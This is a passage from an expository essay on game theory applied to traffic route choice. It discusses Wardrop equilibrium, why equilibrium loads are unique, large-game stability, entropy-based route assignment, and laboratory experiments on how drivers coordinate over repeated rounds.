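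*A fixed point characterization of the dominancesolvability of lattice games* (2007) proves a similar result for another broad class of games in which players want to do the opposite of one another, and applies it to competing firms. The result explains why Bernheim's two firms could deduce their outputs but his three could not. With one rival producing q, a firm's best reply is 60 − q/2, and applying this formula twice gives back the starting output only if that output is 40. With two rivals each producing q, the best reply is 60 − q, and applying it twice gives back any starting output from 0 to 60.

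The same gap between uniqueness and reasoning appears in smaller groups of drivers. The calculation for N drivers gives two thresholds for w:

| Drivers | Equilibrium is unique if w exceeds | Reasoning reaches it if w exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 10 | 8 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 50 | 1.6 minutes | 78.4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 5 seconds | 79.9 minutes |

For Ann and Bob, the two thresholds are the same. In larger groups, each car affects travel times less, so weaker tastes are enough to remove the other equilibria. But the group as a whole can still make one road up to 80 minutes slower than the other, and a driver who has no idea what the others will do has to allow for that.

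### Uncertainty about tastes and roads

So far the drivers have known how tastes are distributed, though not any one person's taste. Morris and Shin also allow the average taste to be unknown, so a driver who likes A has some reason to think that others like it too. She then expects A to be busier, which weakens her own reason to take it. In the normally distributed version of the identical-roads game, the standard deviation needed for deletion to finish rises from about 64 minutes to about 90 if drivers know nothing about the average beforehand. This agrees with a more general point in Guesnerie's *Strategic Substitutabilities versus Strategic Complementarities* (2005), that incomplete information often helps people coordinate when they want to do the same as others, but may make coordination harder when they want to do the opposite.

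Drivers can also differ in what they know about the roads. In *Bayesian Equilibria of Heterogeneous Non-Atomic Routing Games with Private Information*, Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and colleagues (2026) model a network in which a company routes a fleet of vehicles while a continuum of other drivers choose for themselves. Travel times depend on traffic and on uncertain events such as accidents or roadworks. The company and the drivers know how likely each possibility is, and each receives a private message that may reveal more. Ambrogio and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium if travel times rise with traffic and the rise does not steepen too sharply. Roads whose travel times rise linearly, like those in the running examples, meet this condition.

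This result does not determine which drivers take which road. In one of the paper's examples, drivers choose between two roads, the first of which may be slower than usual, and each independent driver receives one of two messages. In equilibrium, 5 in 12 of the drivers with the first message and 11 in 12 of those with the second take the first road. Both roads then take equally long, whether or not the first is slower than usual, so neither message gives a driver a reason to prefer one road. Different information divides the drivers into groups but leaves those within a group as interchangeable as before, whereas tastes that vary continuously give almost every driver a strict preference. The theorem also does not address whether drivers could find the equilibrium by reasoning alone.

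### Are the differences large enough?

An objection to this approach is that reasoning succeeds only if some tastes are extremely strong. With evenly spread tastes, some drivers would have to prefer 100 minutes in a traffic jam on A to 20 minutes on an empty B, but few people would.

The problem also arises in games that don't involve roads. Mason and Valentinyi (2007), in *The Existence and Uniqueness of Monotone Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Bayesian Games*, show that a wide class of games with private information has exactly one equilibrium if a player's own characteristics affect their choice more than the other players' strategies do. They acknowledge that their approach "requires large heterogeneity". Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in the identical-roads game much smaller differences between drivers also give a unique equilibrium. But when each driver's choice depends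 mostly on what the others do, the drivers cannot deduce that equilibrium from their rationality.

*Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* (Harrison and Jara-Moroni, 2021) offers a way to do without large differences. It studies games with two choices in which players want to do the opposite of one another and each has slightly inaccurate information about the situation. If the players' payoffs are unequal, only one equilibrium remains as the inaccuracy vanishes, and the differences in payoffs determine the order in which players switch from one choice to the other. These differences distinguish the players much as numbering the drivers would. The result does not cover drivers with equal payoffs, such as the original 18.

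A defender of the view can also reply that differences in taste need not determine the outcome alone. Suppose w is only 5 minutes, but the continuum of drivers already expect an even split, perhaps because a traffic report predicts one. Each driver then takes the road they prefer, and the forecast comes true. The drivers only have to agree on what share of them will take A. Their tastes determine who takes which road, so no driver needs to know who else is on A.

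The weaker the tastes, the more accurate that number has to be. With w = 5, if everyone expects 51 percent on A, only 34 percent take it, and if everyone expects 54 percent, nobody does. Mistakes that differ from driver to driver do less harm than shared ones. A driver who overestimates the traffic on A by one percentage point behaves like someone who likes A 1.6 minutes less, and if as many drivers underestimate it by the same amount, the effects largely cancel. A single traffic report that everyone believes could easily produce a shared mistake.

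In a finite group, the split can be uneven even when expectations are correct. If 50 drivers each take the road they prefer, the numbers on the two roads vary as they do in the even lottery, and this variation adds 0.8 minutes to the average trip. But with w = 5, taking the preferred road is worth an average of 1.25 minutes more to a driver than being assigned a road without regard to taste, so the drivers are better off on balance than in a pure equilibrium that ignores their preferences.

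## The view that only the number on each road matters

A traffic engineer who counts 12 cars on the main road and 6 on the side road can work out every travel time without knowing who is driving. According to a view common in traffic science and in the theory of games with many players, a theory of route choice should predict how many drivers take each road and leave open which drivers they are. On this view, drivers are missing nothing important if they can't work out by reasoning who will take which road.

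### Wardrop equilibrium

The standard prediction dates from 1952, when Wardrop, in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, wanted to estimate how traffic would spread over alternative routes after a road improvement. He suggested that the trip would take equally long on every route in use, and that a single vehicle would take longer on any other route. He thought this likely because traffic would tend to settle once no driver could save time by changing routes. In *Wardrop Equilibria*, Correa and Stier-Moses (2010) find the same idea in earlier work by Kohl and Knight, and report that planners use it to decide where to expand roads and how high to set tolls.

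A *Wardrop equilibrium* treats traffic as a fluid, so that no single driver affects any travel time. Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust perfect equilibrium in large games* that it is a Nash equilibrium of a game with a continuum of players. To find it for the roads of the 18-driver game, let x be the amount of traffic on the main road, with fractions allowed. The two roads take equally long when 6 + 2x = 12 + 3(18 − x), which gives x = 12 and a trip of 30 minutes.

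*Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) has a more realistic example. In one hour, 7,000 vehicles choose between a road that takes 20 minutes when empty and one that takes 10 minutes but has half the capacity. In equilibrium, 3,376 vehicles take the first road and 3,624 the second, and both roads take 21 minutes. About 10²¹⁰³ assignments of vehicles to roads have that load, and a planner can ignore the differences between them when comparing travel times.

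### Why there is only one load

With two roads, the travel times can be equal at only one split, because moving traffic from road B to road A makes A slower and B faster.

The same is true of a network with many links, meaning stretches of road between junctions. Suppose that Monday's traffic and Tuesday's are both equilibria. On Monday everyone takes a fastest route, so if we freeze travel times at Monday's level, Tuesday's traffic pattern cannot have a lower total travel time than Monday's. Likewise, at Tuesday's travel times, Monday's pattern cannot have a lower total than Tuesday's. If link a carries x on Monday and y on Tuesday, and t is its travel time, then summing over all links gives

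Σ t(x)(y − x) ≥ 0 and Σ t(y)(x − y) ≥ 0.

Adding the two inequalities gives Σ [t(x) − t(y)](y − x) ≥ 0. But a link is slower on the day it carries more traffic, so every link whose load differs between the days adds a negative term to this sum. The sum can reach zero only if every link carries the same load on both days. Correa and Stier-Moses credit the inequality behind this argument to Smith.

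The proof assumes that travel times strictly increase with traffic. Chen and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. A highway always takes half an hour, and a narrower road also takes half an hour unless more than half the drivers use it, when it takes longer. Any split with at most half the drivers on the narrower road is then an equilibrium, and every trip takes half an hour in all of these equilibria.

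The proof also assumes that every driver has the same travel-time formulas. Milchtaich (2003), in *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks*, shows that the flows remain unique if drivers' costs differ only by fixed amounts. For example, some drivers may prefer a road for its view, as long as congestion affects all drivers' costs equally.

### How the cost of guessing fades

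Real groups of drivers are finite, and their choices may not produce the equilibrium load. In the identical-roads game with N drivers, the average trip is 40/N minutes longer if each driver chooses a road by tossing a fair coin. With a million drivers, that is about two thousandths of a second.

An individual driver can still regret their choice. Suppose N/2 + k drivers end up on the busier road, where the trip takes 60 + 80k/N minutes. A driver who switched to the other road would take 60 − 80(k − 1)/N minutes, saving 80(2k − 1)/N. If k equals √N/2, the standard deviation of the number of drivers on a road, the saving is roughly 80/√N minutes, and slightly less in small groups.

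| Drivers | Pure equilibria | Average trip with coin tosses (minutes) | Saving from switching alone after a typical imbalance | Chance that somebody could save over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 60.8 | 9.7 minutes | 89% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ | 60.04 | 2.4 minutes | 68% |
| 10,000 | about 10³⁰⁰⁸ | 60.004 | 48 seconds | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | about 10³⁰¹⁰²⁷ | 60.00004 | 5 seconds | less than 1 in 10³⁵ |

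The average trip improves faster than the individual saving because drivers on the quieter road gain almost as much as those on the busier road lose. The lack of coordination is still a nuisance with 50 drivers, but with a million there is hardly anything to gain by choosing one equilibrium over another, even though there are vastly more of them.

Other equilibria share this property with coin-tossing. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020), in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*, consider the same network of two identical roads, including equilibria in which only some drivers randomize. As the number of drivers grows, the load in every equilibrium approaches an even split. They also prove a similar result for congestion games in general, including those with different kinds of drivers. If each player's weight shrinks to zero while total traffic approaches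 a fixed amount, the loads in any sequence of equilibria approach the Wardrop equilibria of the continuum game. With enough drivers, an observer who knows that they are in equilibrium can therefore predict the load on the identical roads without knowing whether the drivers used a lottery or a numbered list.

The weights have to shrink. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) stresses this when it warns that the continuum may be a good approximation only for very large numbers of players. The identical-roads game meets this condition because its formula divides n by N, as if the roads became wider when more people used them. The 18-driver game has no such adjustment, so if 1,800 drivers used its roads, each car would still add two or three minutes. If they all followed the shared equilibrium lottery, a typical imbalance would make one road about 104 minutes slower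 than the other, compared with 10 minutes for 18 drivers. The gap would be smaller in proportion to the trips, which would take about 36 hours, but it would not be negligible.

Cominetti and colleagues also allow for uncertainty about who is on the road. If many people each have a small chance of driving in a given ten minutes, the load stays random however large the population is. It follows a Poisson distribution, so a road that averages 100 cars typically carries about 10 more or fewer. They find a similar pattern in two years of Thursday-morning counts on a road in Dublin. One can then predict the load's average and spread, but not its exact value.

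### Equilibria that survive hindsight

The economist Ehud Kalai generalized the idea of vanishing regret in a theorem, and *Large Games* (Gradwohl and Kalai, 2021) reviews the results. It calls an equilibrium (ε, ρ)-stable if the probability that any player could gain more than ε by switching afterwards is at most ρ. When 10,000 drivers choose roads by tossing coins, ρ is about 0.2 for an ε of one minute. Kalai proved that, under certain conditions, *all* equilibria of a large game are stable in this sense, and that for any fixed ε the probability ρ falls exponentially as the number of players grows.

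When players randomize, the choices they draw are therefore nearly always close to a pure equilibrium. Kalai calls this self-purification. Unlike Harsanyi's purification, it does not rely on small private differences in taste to turn randomization into definite choices.

Kalai (2006), in *Structural Robustness of Large Games*, goes further and lets the rules change, so that players may move in turn, watch each other, talk, revise their choices or delegate them. An equilibrium is *structurally robust* if players who stick to their original strategies are still choosing best replies after any such change. In one of his examples, each player chooses between two computers and gets a small reward for picking their favourite and a larger one for matching other people. If a few players choose in turn, the later ones will follow the earlier ones. If there are very many players, and each is equally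 likely to favour either computer, about half will choose each one, so everybody can take their favourite. Similarly, if a million drivers in the identical-roads game left one after another, with full knowledge of the traffic ahead, a driver who ignored it and tossed a coin would usually lose only seconds.

Having some irrational players also makes little difference in a large game. If 12,500 of the million drivers insisted on road A while the others tossed coins, A would on average be only one minute slower than B.

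Kalai's theorem has four conditions:

- A player's payoff depends on how many others of each type choose each option, and not on their names.
- No single player has much effect on anybody else's payoff.
- The players' private types are independent of one another.
- There are finitely many types and options.

Gradwohl and Kalai report that later work relaxes the first and last of these. The other two matter more here.

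The minority game violates the second condition. When the two sides are almost equal, a single player who switches can turn every winner into a loser. If 1,000,001 players choose sides by tossing coins, more than 99.8 percent of the time the split is uneven enough that any loser could have won by switching alone. A loser's regret does not shrink as the number of players grows, because each loser still misses the whole prize. The load is also not all that matters to players, since they can't tell from a forecast of 500,000 winners whether they will be among them.

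Gradwohl and Kalai show how shared information can break the third condition. In their example, people choose between staying at home and going out on an evening when a television programme is equally likely to be good or bad. About two-thirds of them know which it is, and they stay in only if it is good. The rest don't know, and want to go out only if fewer than half of the others do. These uninformed people should therefore all go out if the programme is good and all stay in if it is bad. Since they can't tell which it is, many of them will regret their choice in at least one of the two cases, however many people there are.

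### The same traffic on different routes

In networks where routes share roads, equilibrium can determine the number of drivers on each road without determining the number on each route. Suppose 100 drivers pass through two stretches in a row, each with an upper and a lower road like those in the identical-roads game. In equilibrium, 50 drivers use each road on each stretch, and a whole trip takes 120 minutes. There are four routes: upper–upper, upper–lower, lower–upper and lower–lower. Every road carries 50 cars if 50 drivers take upper–upper and 50 take lower–lower, and also if 25 drivers take each of the four routes.

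| Drivers on the four routes | Drivers on each road | Assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 0, 0, 50 | 50 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |
| 40, 10, 10, 40 | 50 | 1.1 × 10⁴⁹ |
| 30, 20, 20, 30 | 50 | 2.2 × 10⁵⁶ |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 50 | 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ |

This problem is far larger in real networks, because they have many more routes than links. *Network Models of Route Choice*, an article from the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, cites practical networks with about ten thousand links and a billion routes in use.

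Planners sometimes need to know more than the number of cars on each link. Boyles and colleagues explain that cars pollute more when their engines are cold, so forecasting emissions requires knowing how far the cars on a link have already travelled. A planner who wants to know which neighbourhoods would benefit from a new road must also know where its users live. Neither task requires identifying individual drivers.

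The usual remedy is to pick the route loads with the highest *entropy*, which is the sum of −h ln(h/d) over all routes, where h is the number of drivers on a route and d is the total number of drivers. The entropy is 69.3 for the first row of the table and 138.6 for the last, close to the natural logarithms of the numbers of assignments, 66.8 and 131.7. The rule therefore in effect chooses the route loads that the most assignments produce.

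Boyles and colleagues justify this by comparing drivers to gas molecules in a box. All the molecules could gather in the top half, but there are far more ways for them to spread out. If drivers choose independently among equally fast routes, every assignment of drivers to routes is equally likely, so the most likely route loads are those produced by the most assignments. In the example, about 97 percent of the assignments that put 50 cars on each road have between 20 and 30 drivers on every route.

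The rule also implies that drivers who face the same choice split in the same proportions wherever they come from. In another of the textbook's examples, 40 vehicles from one town and 120 from another choose between the same two roads, which carry traffic in the ratio 1 to 3. The link loads would be the same if every vehicle from the first town took one road and every vehicle from the second took the other, but under the entropy rule both groups split 1 to 3. In practice, this condition alone nearly determines the route loads. In a model of the Chicago region, the link loads leave over 90 million degrees of freedom in the route loads, and requiring equal proportions reduces that to 91.

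Counting assignments may help an observer predict what drivers will do, but it gives a driver no reason to choose one route over another, because every route takes 120 minutes in every row of the table. The split with the most assignments also need not be an equilibrium. In the 18-driver game, 48,620 assignments put nine cars on each road, while only 18,564 produce the equilibrium split, with 12 cars on the main road. The entropy rule avoids selecting a non-equilibrium split only because it takes the equilibrium link loads as given.

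The rule also assumes that each driver's choice of road is independent of their earlier choices. If drivers who start on an upper road prefer to stay on the upper roads, perhaps to avoid changing lanes, the route loads could be close to 50, 0, 0, 50 without anyone making a mistake. Boyles and colleagues acknowledge that little or no research has tested the rule directly, and defend it mainly by saying that nobody has found a better one that people agree on.

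### When drivers differ

If congestion affects some drivers more than others, even the link loads may differ between equilibria. One of Milchtaich's examples has three classes of driver, with three-sevenths of the drivers in the first and two-sevenths in each of the others. They can all take a common road, and each class also has an alternative route that partly overlaps with another class's. In one equilibrium, the first class takes the common road, the other two take their alternatives, and everyone's cost is 18/7. In another, the first class takes its alternative, the other two take the common road, and everyone's cost is 24/7, a third higher. The common road carries three-sevenths of the traffic in the first equilibrium and four-sevenths in the second.

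Everyone in this game is affected by which class takes which road. In another of Milchtaich's examples, the classes disagree about which equilibrium is better. From one equilibrium to the other, the first class's cost falls from 3.41 to 3.08, while the second's rises from 0.77 to 0.88 and the third's from 2.46 to 3.02. A prediction of "the equilibrium load" is therefore incomplete even for someone who cares only about travel costs.

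Whether such cases can occur depends on the shape of the network. Milchtaich proves that if the routes run side by side without sharing any links, the loads are unique however much the users' costs differ. This result covers both two-road games. He also identifies a few slightly more complicated networks with the same property, and shows that every other network allows several equilibrium costs for some mix of users.

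*Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* (Milchtaich, 2000) studies games with a continuum of players, each of whom picks one option and likes it less the more people pick it. Players may differ in how much they mind the crowding. Every equilibrium puts the same load on each option, and the equilibrium itself is *generically* unique, which roughly means that games with more than one are exceptions that small changes in payoffs would remove. When the equilibrium is unique and there are two roads and several types of driver, at most one type uses both roads.

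This seems to answer who goes where, but only for types, because Milchtaich treats two assignments as the same equilibrium if the same share of each type takes each road. In a continuum version of the 18-driver game with a single type, the unique equilibrium has two-thirds of the drivers on the main road, but it doesn't specify which drivers.

### Expecting the right load

Kalai's theorems apply to players who are already in equilibrium. A coin toss is a good choice for a driver who expects an even split. But if each of a million drivers expects 51 percent of the others to take road A, they all expect A to be 1.6 minutes slower and take B. The trip then takes each of them 100 minutes, and any one of them could have saved 80 minutes by switching alone. Adding more drivers does not reduce this loss.

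Common knowledge of rationality doesn't rule out such a forecast, so the drivers have a coordination problem even if nobody cares who is on which road.

Chen and colleagues think that a shared lottery solves the problem. They acknowledge that drivers in a continuum would struggle to coordinate on one particular pure equilibrium unless a planner gave each of them a role. But if travel times strictly increase with traffic, there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium of the kind they study, and everyone can follow it by choosing a road at random with the same probabilities. This gives the drivers an obvious load to expect on each road, provided that they all accept symmetry as a guide. However, an indifferent driver still has no reason to randomize. Li, Wang and Nie (2023), in *Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational*, trace this objection to Harsanyi and count it among the main criticisms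 of Wardrop equilibrium.

Traffic scientists usually assume that drivers have correct expectations. Boyles and colleagues derive Wardrop's principle from two assumptions, that drivers want the fastest route and that they know all the travel times. They consider the second assumption reasonable for commuters, who make the same trip every day, but poor for tourists. Li and colleagues replace the second assumption with a model in which travellers add up the costs they have experienced on each route and favour routes with lower totals. They prove that, under mild conditions, traffic then approaches a Wardrop equilibrium from any starting point. Wardrop also expected traffic to settle over time, and laboratory groups have come close to the equilibrium load over many rounds. But drivers who choose only once have no earlier trips to learn from.

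## Whether repeated play settles who takes which road

Commuters who make the same trip every morning have a record of what the others tend to do, and in theory that record can be enough for each of them to settle on one road. In experiments, groups that play the same congestion game many times usually come close to the equilibrium load on each road, but most of their members keep changing roads.

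### Why improvement has to stop

Rosenthal's proof that every congestion game has a pure equilibrium also points to a way of reaching one. It relies on the quantity that later writers called the *potential*. To work it out for the 18-driver game, imagine the cars on each road arriving one after another. Write down how long each would take if no more cars came after it, and add up these times for both roads. With 13 cars on the main road and 5 on the side road, the potential is

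(8 + 10 + … + 32) + (15 + 18 + … + 27) = 260 + 105 = 365.

If a main-road driver now switches, the first sum loses its 32 and the second sum gains a 30. The potential falls by 2, the number of minutes that driver saves. Any switch by a single driver changes the potential by the same amount as it changes that driver's travel time, so every switch that saves the driver time lowers the potential.

| Cars on main / side road | Potential | Total travel time (minutes) |
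|---|---|---|
| 18 / 0 | 450 | 756 |
| 14 / 4 | 372 | 572 |
| 13 / 5 | 365 | 551 |
| 12 / 6 | 363 | 540 |
| 11 / 7 | 366 | 539 |
| 10 / 8 | 374 | 548 |
| 0 / 18 | 729 | 1,188 |

There are only finitely many assignments, so the potential cannot keep falling. If drivers switch one at a time and only to save time, they eventually reach an assignment from which nobody can gain by switching, which is a pure equilibrium. In the 18-driver game this takes at most twelve switches, since each one brings the split one car closer to 12/6. Total travel time is lowest at 11/7, so the switching does not minimize it.

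The potential is 363 in all 18,564 equilibria, so it can't be used to choose among them. Which equilibrium the drivers reach depends on where they start and who moves first. If all 18 start on the main road, the first six to leave stay on the side road, and they can be any six. If 13 start on the main road and five on the side road, the five stay and one of the 13 joins them, so the drivers can reach only 13 of the equilibria. The history of play can therefore lead drivers to different roads even when the rules are the same for all of them.

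Real commuters switch roads without waiting for one another. With 13 cars on the main road and 5 on the side road, each main-road driver could save two minutes by switching alone. If all 13 switch on the same morning, all 18 cars end up on the side road and take 66 minutes. The next morning everybody takes the main road, and the morning after that everybody is back on the side road. A little reluctance to switch is enough to break this cycle. If each of the 13 switches with a probability of one in ten, exactly one of them switches on about 37 percent of such mornings, and the group is then in equilibrium. As long as drivers with nothing to gain stay where they are, the group will eventually reach a 12/6 split and keep it.

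More elaborate models of learning mostly give the same result. Kets discusses *fictitious play*, in which each player expects the others to make each choice as often as they have so far. In every congestion game, the players' beliefs then approach an equilibrium. Other standard models typically lead players to pure equilibria in games of this kind. A model that physicists developed for the minority game is an exception. Each player has a few randomly chosen rules for reacting to recent results and favours the rules that would have worked best, but ignores the effect of their own choice on the outcome. In this model, the numbers on the two sides typically keep fluctuating. If the players allow for their own effect, they settle on a pure equilibrium.

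The same oversight would matter in the 18-driver game. At a 12/6 split, a driver who forgets that their own car adds to the traffic sees no harm in switching roads.

### Taking turns

Repetition also creates new equilibria. Suppose the drivers have a list that names one of the 18,564 pure equilibria for each of 200 mornings. No driver gains by departing from it, so every such list is an equilibrium of the 200-round game. There are more than 10⁸⁵³ such lists. Some keep every driver on the same road throughout, while others have drivers take turns, so a group can have a settled arrangement even if its members change roads every day.

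Drivers who take turns can do slightly better than a fixed 12/6 split. At 11/7 the average trip takes 29.94 minutes, but the seven drivers on the side road need 33. If all drivers take equal turns on the side road, each gets the average over time. A driver whose turn it is could save three minutes by taking the main road. If the others then went back to a fixed 12/6 split for good, that driver would lose only about three seconds a morning, and the loss would take 54 mornings to cancel the gain.

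Game theorists call general results of this kind *folk theorems*. Roughly, if players are patient enough and can detect when someone deviates, they can sustain any outcome that is better for each of them than the worst the others could impose. *Daily Commuting* (Berliant 2022) applies these theorems to traffic. In one example, commuters pass through four stretches in a row, each with a road that always costs 2 and a road whose cost equals the amount of traffic on it. With 4 units of traffic, half take each road in equilibrium, and a trip costs 8. If each unit instead took the variable road on only one stretch, with a different stretch for each unit, a trip would cost 7. But any commuter could then cut their own cost to 4 by taking the variable road every time, so the commuters need some threat to sustain the arrangement.

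In a continuum of commuters, the threat works only if enough people can observe what a given commuter does. If nobody can, the only equilibria of the repeated game are those of a single morning, repeated. Berliant regards which case applies as an empirical question. He notes that rush-hour speeds on a highway in St. Louis fell in the last three months before it closed in January 2008. One would expect this if drivers had been holding back for the sake of future mornings, but speeds on a single road can fall for many other reasons.

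In *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues (2005) looked for turn-taking in a laboratory experiment where pairs of participants chose between a freeway and a side road at least 300 times. Each player earned 0 points if both took the freeway and lost 200 if both took the side road. If they split up, the freeway driver earned 300 and the side-road driver lost 100. In a single round the freeway is the better choice whatever the other player does, so two rational players would earn nothing. Over repeated rounds, players could average 100 points each by taking turns, and 17 of the 24 pairs learned to do so, sometimes only after 200 rounds or more. The experimenters had hinted at turn-taking by telling participants that everyone could reach 100 points with varying decisions.

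Turn-taking is much harder to discover in a larger group. If players change roads at random, it can begin only after a round in which half of them move one way and half the other. Helbing and colleagues calculate the expected wait for such a round as 2ᴺ × ((N/2)!)² / N!, divided by the product of the players' switching frequencies. If everyone switches half the time, the wait is 8 rounds for two players, 43 for four and about 1.4 million for 18. Prior experience helps. When two pairs who had already learned to take turns formed a group of four, they took turns again almost at once, while inexperienced players in groups of four delayed it. In the 18-driver game, turn-taking would save three seconds a trip.

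### Eighteen drivers over 200 rounds

Selten and colleagues ran 12 sessions of the 18-driver game. In six of them, participants learned after each round only the travel time on their own road, and in the other six they also learned the time on the other road. All participants knew that the main road was faster if both roads carried the same number of cars, but the experimenters did not give them the formulas for the travel times.

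The side road carried an average of 5.98 cars in the sessions with feedback on one road and 6.06 in the sessions with feedback on both, compared with 6 in a pure equilibrium. The number kept fluctuating from round to round until the end, with a standard deviation between 1.53 and 1.94 cars depending on the session. Each car that changes roads alters the difference in travel times by five minutes, so one road was typically about eight to ten minutes slower than the other.

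Selten and colleagues reject the explanation that fluctuations of this size came from all 18 participants using the shared equilibrium lottery. The lottery would put an average of only 5.72 cars on the side road, and the standard deviation would be 1.98, higher than in any session. It would also produce about 7.8 road changes a round, 72 percent more than the participants made.

The participants did not settle into fixed roles either. In an average round, about a quarter of them changed roads. Four people took the main road in all 200 rounds, but in every session the average participant last changed roads between rounds 155 and 190. When participants were told the travel times on both roads, they changed less often over time in all six sessions, but when they were told only about the road they had taken, there was no common trend across sessions, perhaps because they had to take the other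 road to find out how long it took. Participants who changed roads more often earned less on average.

Participants also reacted to the same experience in opposite ways. Selten and colleagues classify 44 percent of them as "direct" responders, who tended to leave a road after a slow trip. Another 14 percent were "contrary" responders, who tended to leave after a fast trip, presumably because they expected others to crowd onto that road. The remaining 42 percent fitted neither pattern. The two habits partly cancel out because, when the main road has been crowded, direct responders tend to leave it and contrary responders on the side road tend to join it.

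These habits need not reflect lasting differences between people. In a simulation, 18 players who began identical became more likely to repeat choices that had worked well. They developed different habits, and their average load, fluctuations and road changes all fell within the range seen in the laboratory.

### How the load can hold while drivers change places

Qi, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I*, examined who switches roads and when. They recruited 312 students at Tianjin University for eight games between 2015 and 2019. One game used the formulas of the 18-driver game but had 16 drivers, so the pure equilibrium puts 11 on the main road and 5 on the side road. The average load was 10.6 on the main road and 5.4 on the side road. The standard deviation of the load was 1.95, slightly more than the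 1.84 expected if every driver chose at random with the same equilibrium probabilities. These drivers therefore coordinated no better from round to round than they would have by choosing at random.

In a similar game with 16 drivers, the main road took 5 + 2n minutes and the side road 12 + 3n, where n is the number of drivers on that road. Both roads took 27 minutes when 11 drivers used the main road and 5 used the side road. Qi and colleagues fitted a curve to how often participants switched after different travel times. According to the curve, after a round in which both roads took equally long, a main-road driver has a 19 percent chance of switching and a side-road driver a 40 percent chance. On average, about two drivers then leave each road, so the number on each stays roughly the same even though some of the drivers change. If drivers decide independently, the chance that none of them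 switches is less than 1 percent.

The potential argument fails here because it assumes that drivers with nothing to gain stay on their current road. Switching may have looked harmless to participants. They had seen two equal travel times, and without the formulas they could not work out that their own car would make the other road two or three minutes slower. The curve also shows a preference for the main road, which Qi and colleagues attribute partly to a dislike of risk, since travel times vary more on the side road.

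Ignorance of the formulas cannot be the whole explanation, though. Mak and colleagues explained the costs in their eight-route network to all 180 participants, and after every round they reported the traffic and cost on each route and segment. Five groups of 18 chose a whole route at the start of each round. Five other groups chose one segment at a time and learned on the way how many players had reached each junction. Averaged over 50 rounds, both came close to the equilibrium load:

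| Route | Drivers in equilibrium | Average when choosing a whole route | Average when choosing by segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B–C–D | 3 | 2.70 | 2.97 |
| A–B–C–G | 1 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| A–B–F–G | 2 | 1.70 | 1.95 |
| A–B–F–I | 0 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| A–E–F–G | 2 | 1.41 | 1.83 |
| A–E–F–I | 0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| A–E–H–I | 8 | 7.55 | 7.69 |
| A–E–H–J | 2 | 1.99 | 1.90 |

Participants who chose whole routes changed route an average of 28.5 times out of a possible 49, compared with 24.4 times for those who chose by segment. Switching declined with experience, but at the end about 40 percent of participants were still changing route from one round to the next. The table also shows only averages, and results varied a good deal between rounds. Trips cost an average of 113 for participants who chose whole routes and 111 for those who chose by segment, compared with 100 in equilibrium.

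Mak and colleagues explain these patterns with a model in which players look only at the previous round. Players are drawn to routes that would have cost them less, but they also tend to repeat their last choice regardless of cost, a tendency called inertia. Inertia was stronger in the second half of the sessions, which helped stabilize the load, but it was far too weak to settle who took which route. According to the estimates for all sessions combined, a player facing eight equally costly routes would keep the same one only about 46 percent of the time.

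### Does more information help?

Gisches and Rapoport tested whether groups coordinate better when they learn more about each other. Ten groups of 18 played 60 rounds on the network with four routes. In equilibrium, the routes carry 3, 3, 6 and 6 drivers at a cost of 190 each. In five of the groups, everybody learned the traffic and costs on all four routes after each round. In the other five, participants learned only about the route they had taken. The average loads were almost identical under both kinds of feedback and very close to equilibrium. With full feedback they were 3.09, 3.08, 5.73 and 6.11.

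Average cost measures coordination better than average load does, because errors in opposite directions do not cancel out. In the four-route network, the average trip cost would be 203.33 if everyone used the shared equilibrium lottery. For the 18-driver game, one can calculate the average trip cost from the mean and standard deviation of the load.

| Game and feedback | Pure equilibrium | Observed average | Shared lottery |
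|---|---|---|---|
| 18-driver game, own road only | 30 | 30.9 | 31.2 |
| 18-driver game, both roads | 30 | 30.8 | 31.2 |
| Four routes, own route only (last ten rounds) | 190 | 194.8 | 203.3 |
| Four routes, all routes (last ten rounds) | 190 | 199.4 | 203.3 |

All four groups of sessions did better than the lottery and worse than a pure equilibrium. In the four-route network, participants who knew only about their own route had closed almost two-thirds of the gap between the two by the end, while those with full feedback had closed less than a third. In the 18-driver game, by contrast, information about the other road helped a little.

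Noussair and Qiao (2025) suggest in *Congestion Information and Efficiency* that the effect of information may change over time. In their experiment, informing all users about congestion made outcomes less efficient at first but more efficient in the long run. This does not fully explain Gisches and Rapoport's result, because their participants with full feedback were still doing worse in the last ten of 60 rounds. None of these studies shows that telling people more about traffic is enough for them to settle into roles.

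Individual behaviour in the four-route network varied as widely as in the other experiments. Gisches and Rapoport report what they call a typical group, in which one participant never changed route and four changed almost every round. They conclude that equilibrium describes the group as a whole but not its members.

### When everyone should take the same route

Repeated play settles who takes which road more successfully when the equilibrium puts everyone on the same route. Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, tested a Braess network in which the through route is each driver's best choice whatever the others do. Groups played 40 rounds with the free link and 40 without it. With the link, participants gradually converged on the through route, even though their earnings fell sharply as a result. In this equilibrium all 18 drivers take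 the through route, so knowing how many drivers are on each route also tells us which drivers they are.

Participants could have worked out the dominant route before the first round, but they needed practice. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that people reach an equilibrium by reasoning, even when one step of reasoning is enough.

Learning was also slow in the larger network of Gisches and Rapoport, where adding two free links leads all drivers to abandon the four original routes in equilibrium. With full feedback, an average of 8.6 of the 18 participants took one of those routes in the first round, and 2.4 still did in the sixtieth. Some may have been trying to persuade the others to join them, since everyone would have been better off if the whole group had returned to the original routes.

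### Market-entry games and fixed roles

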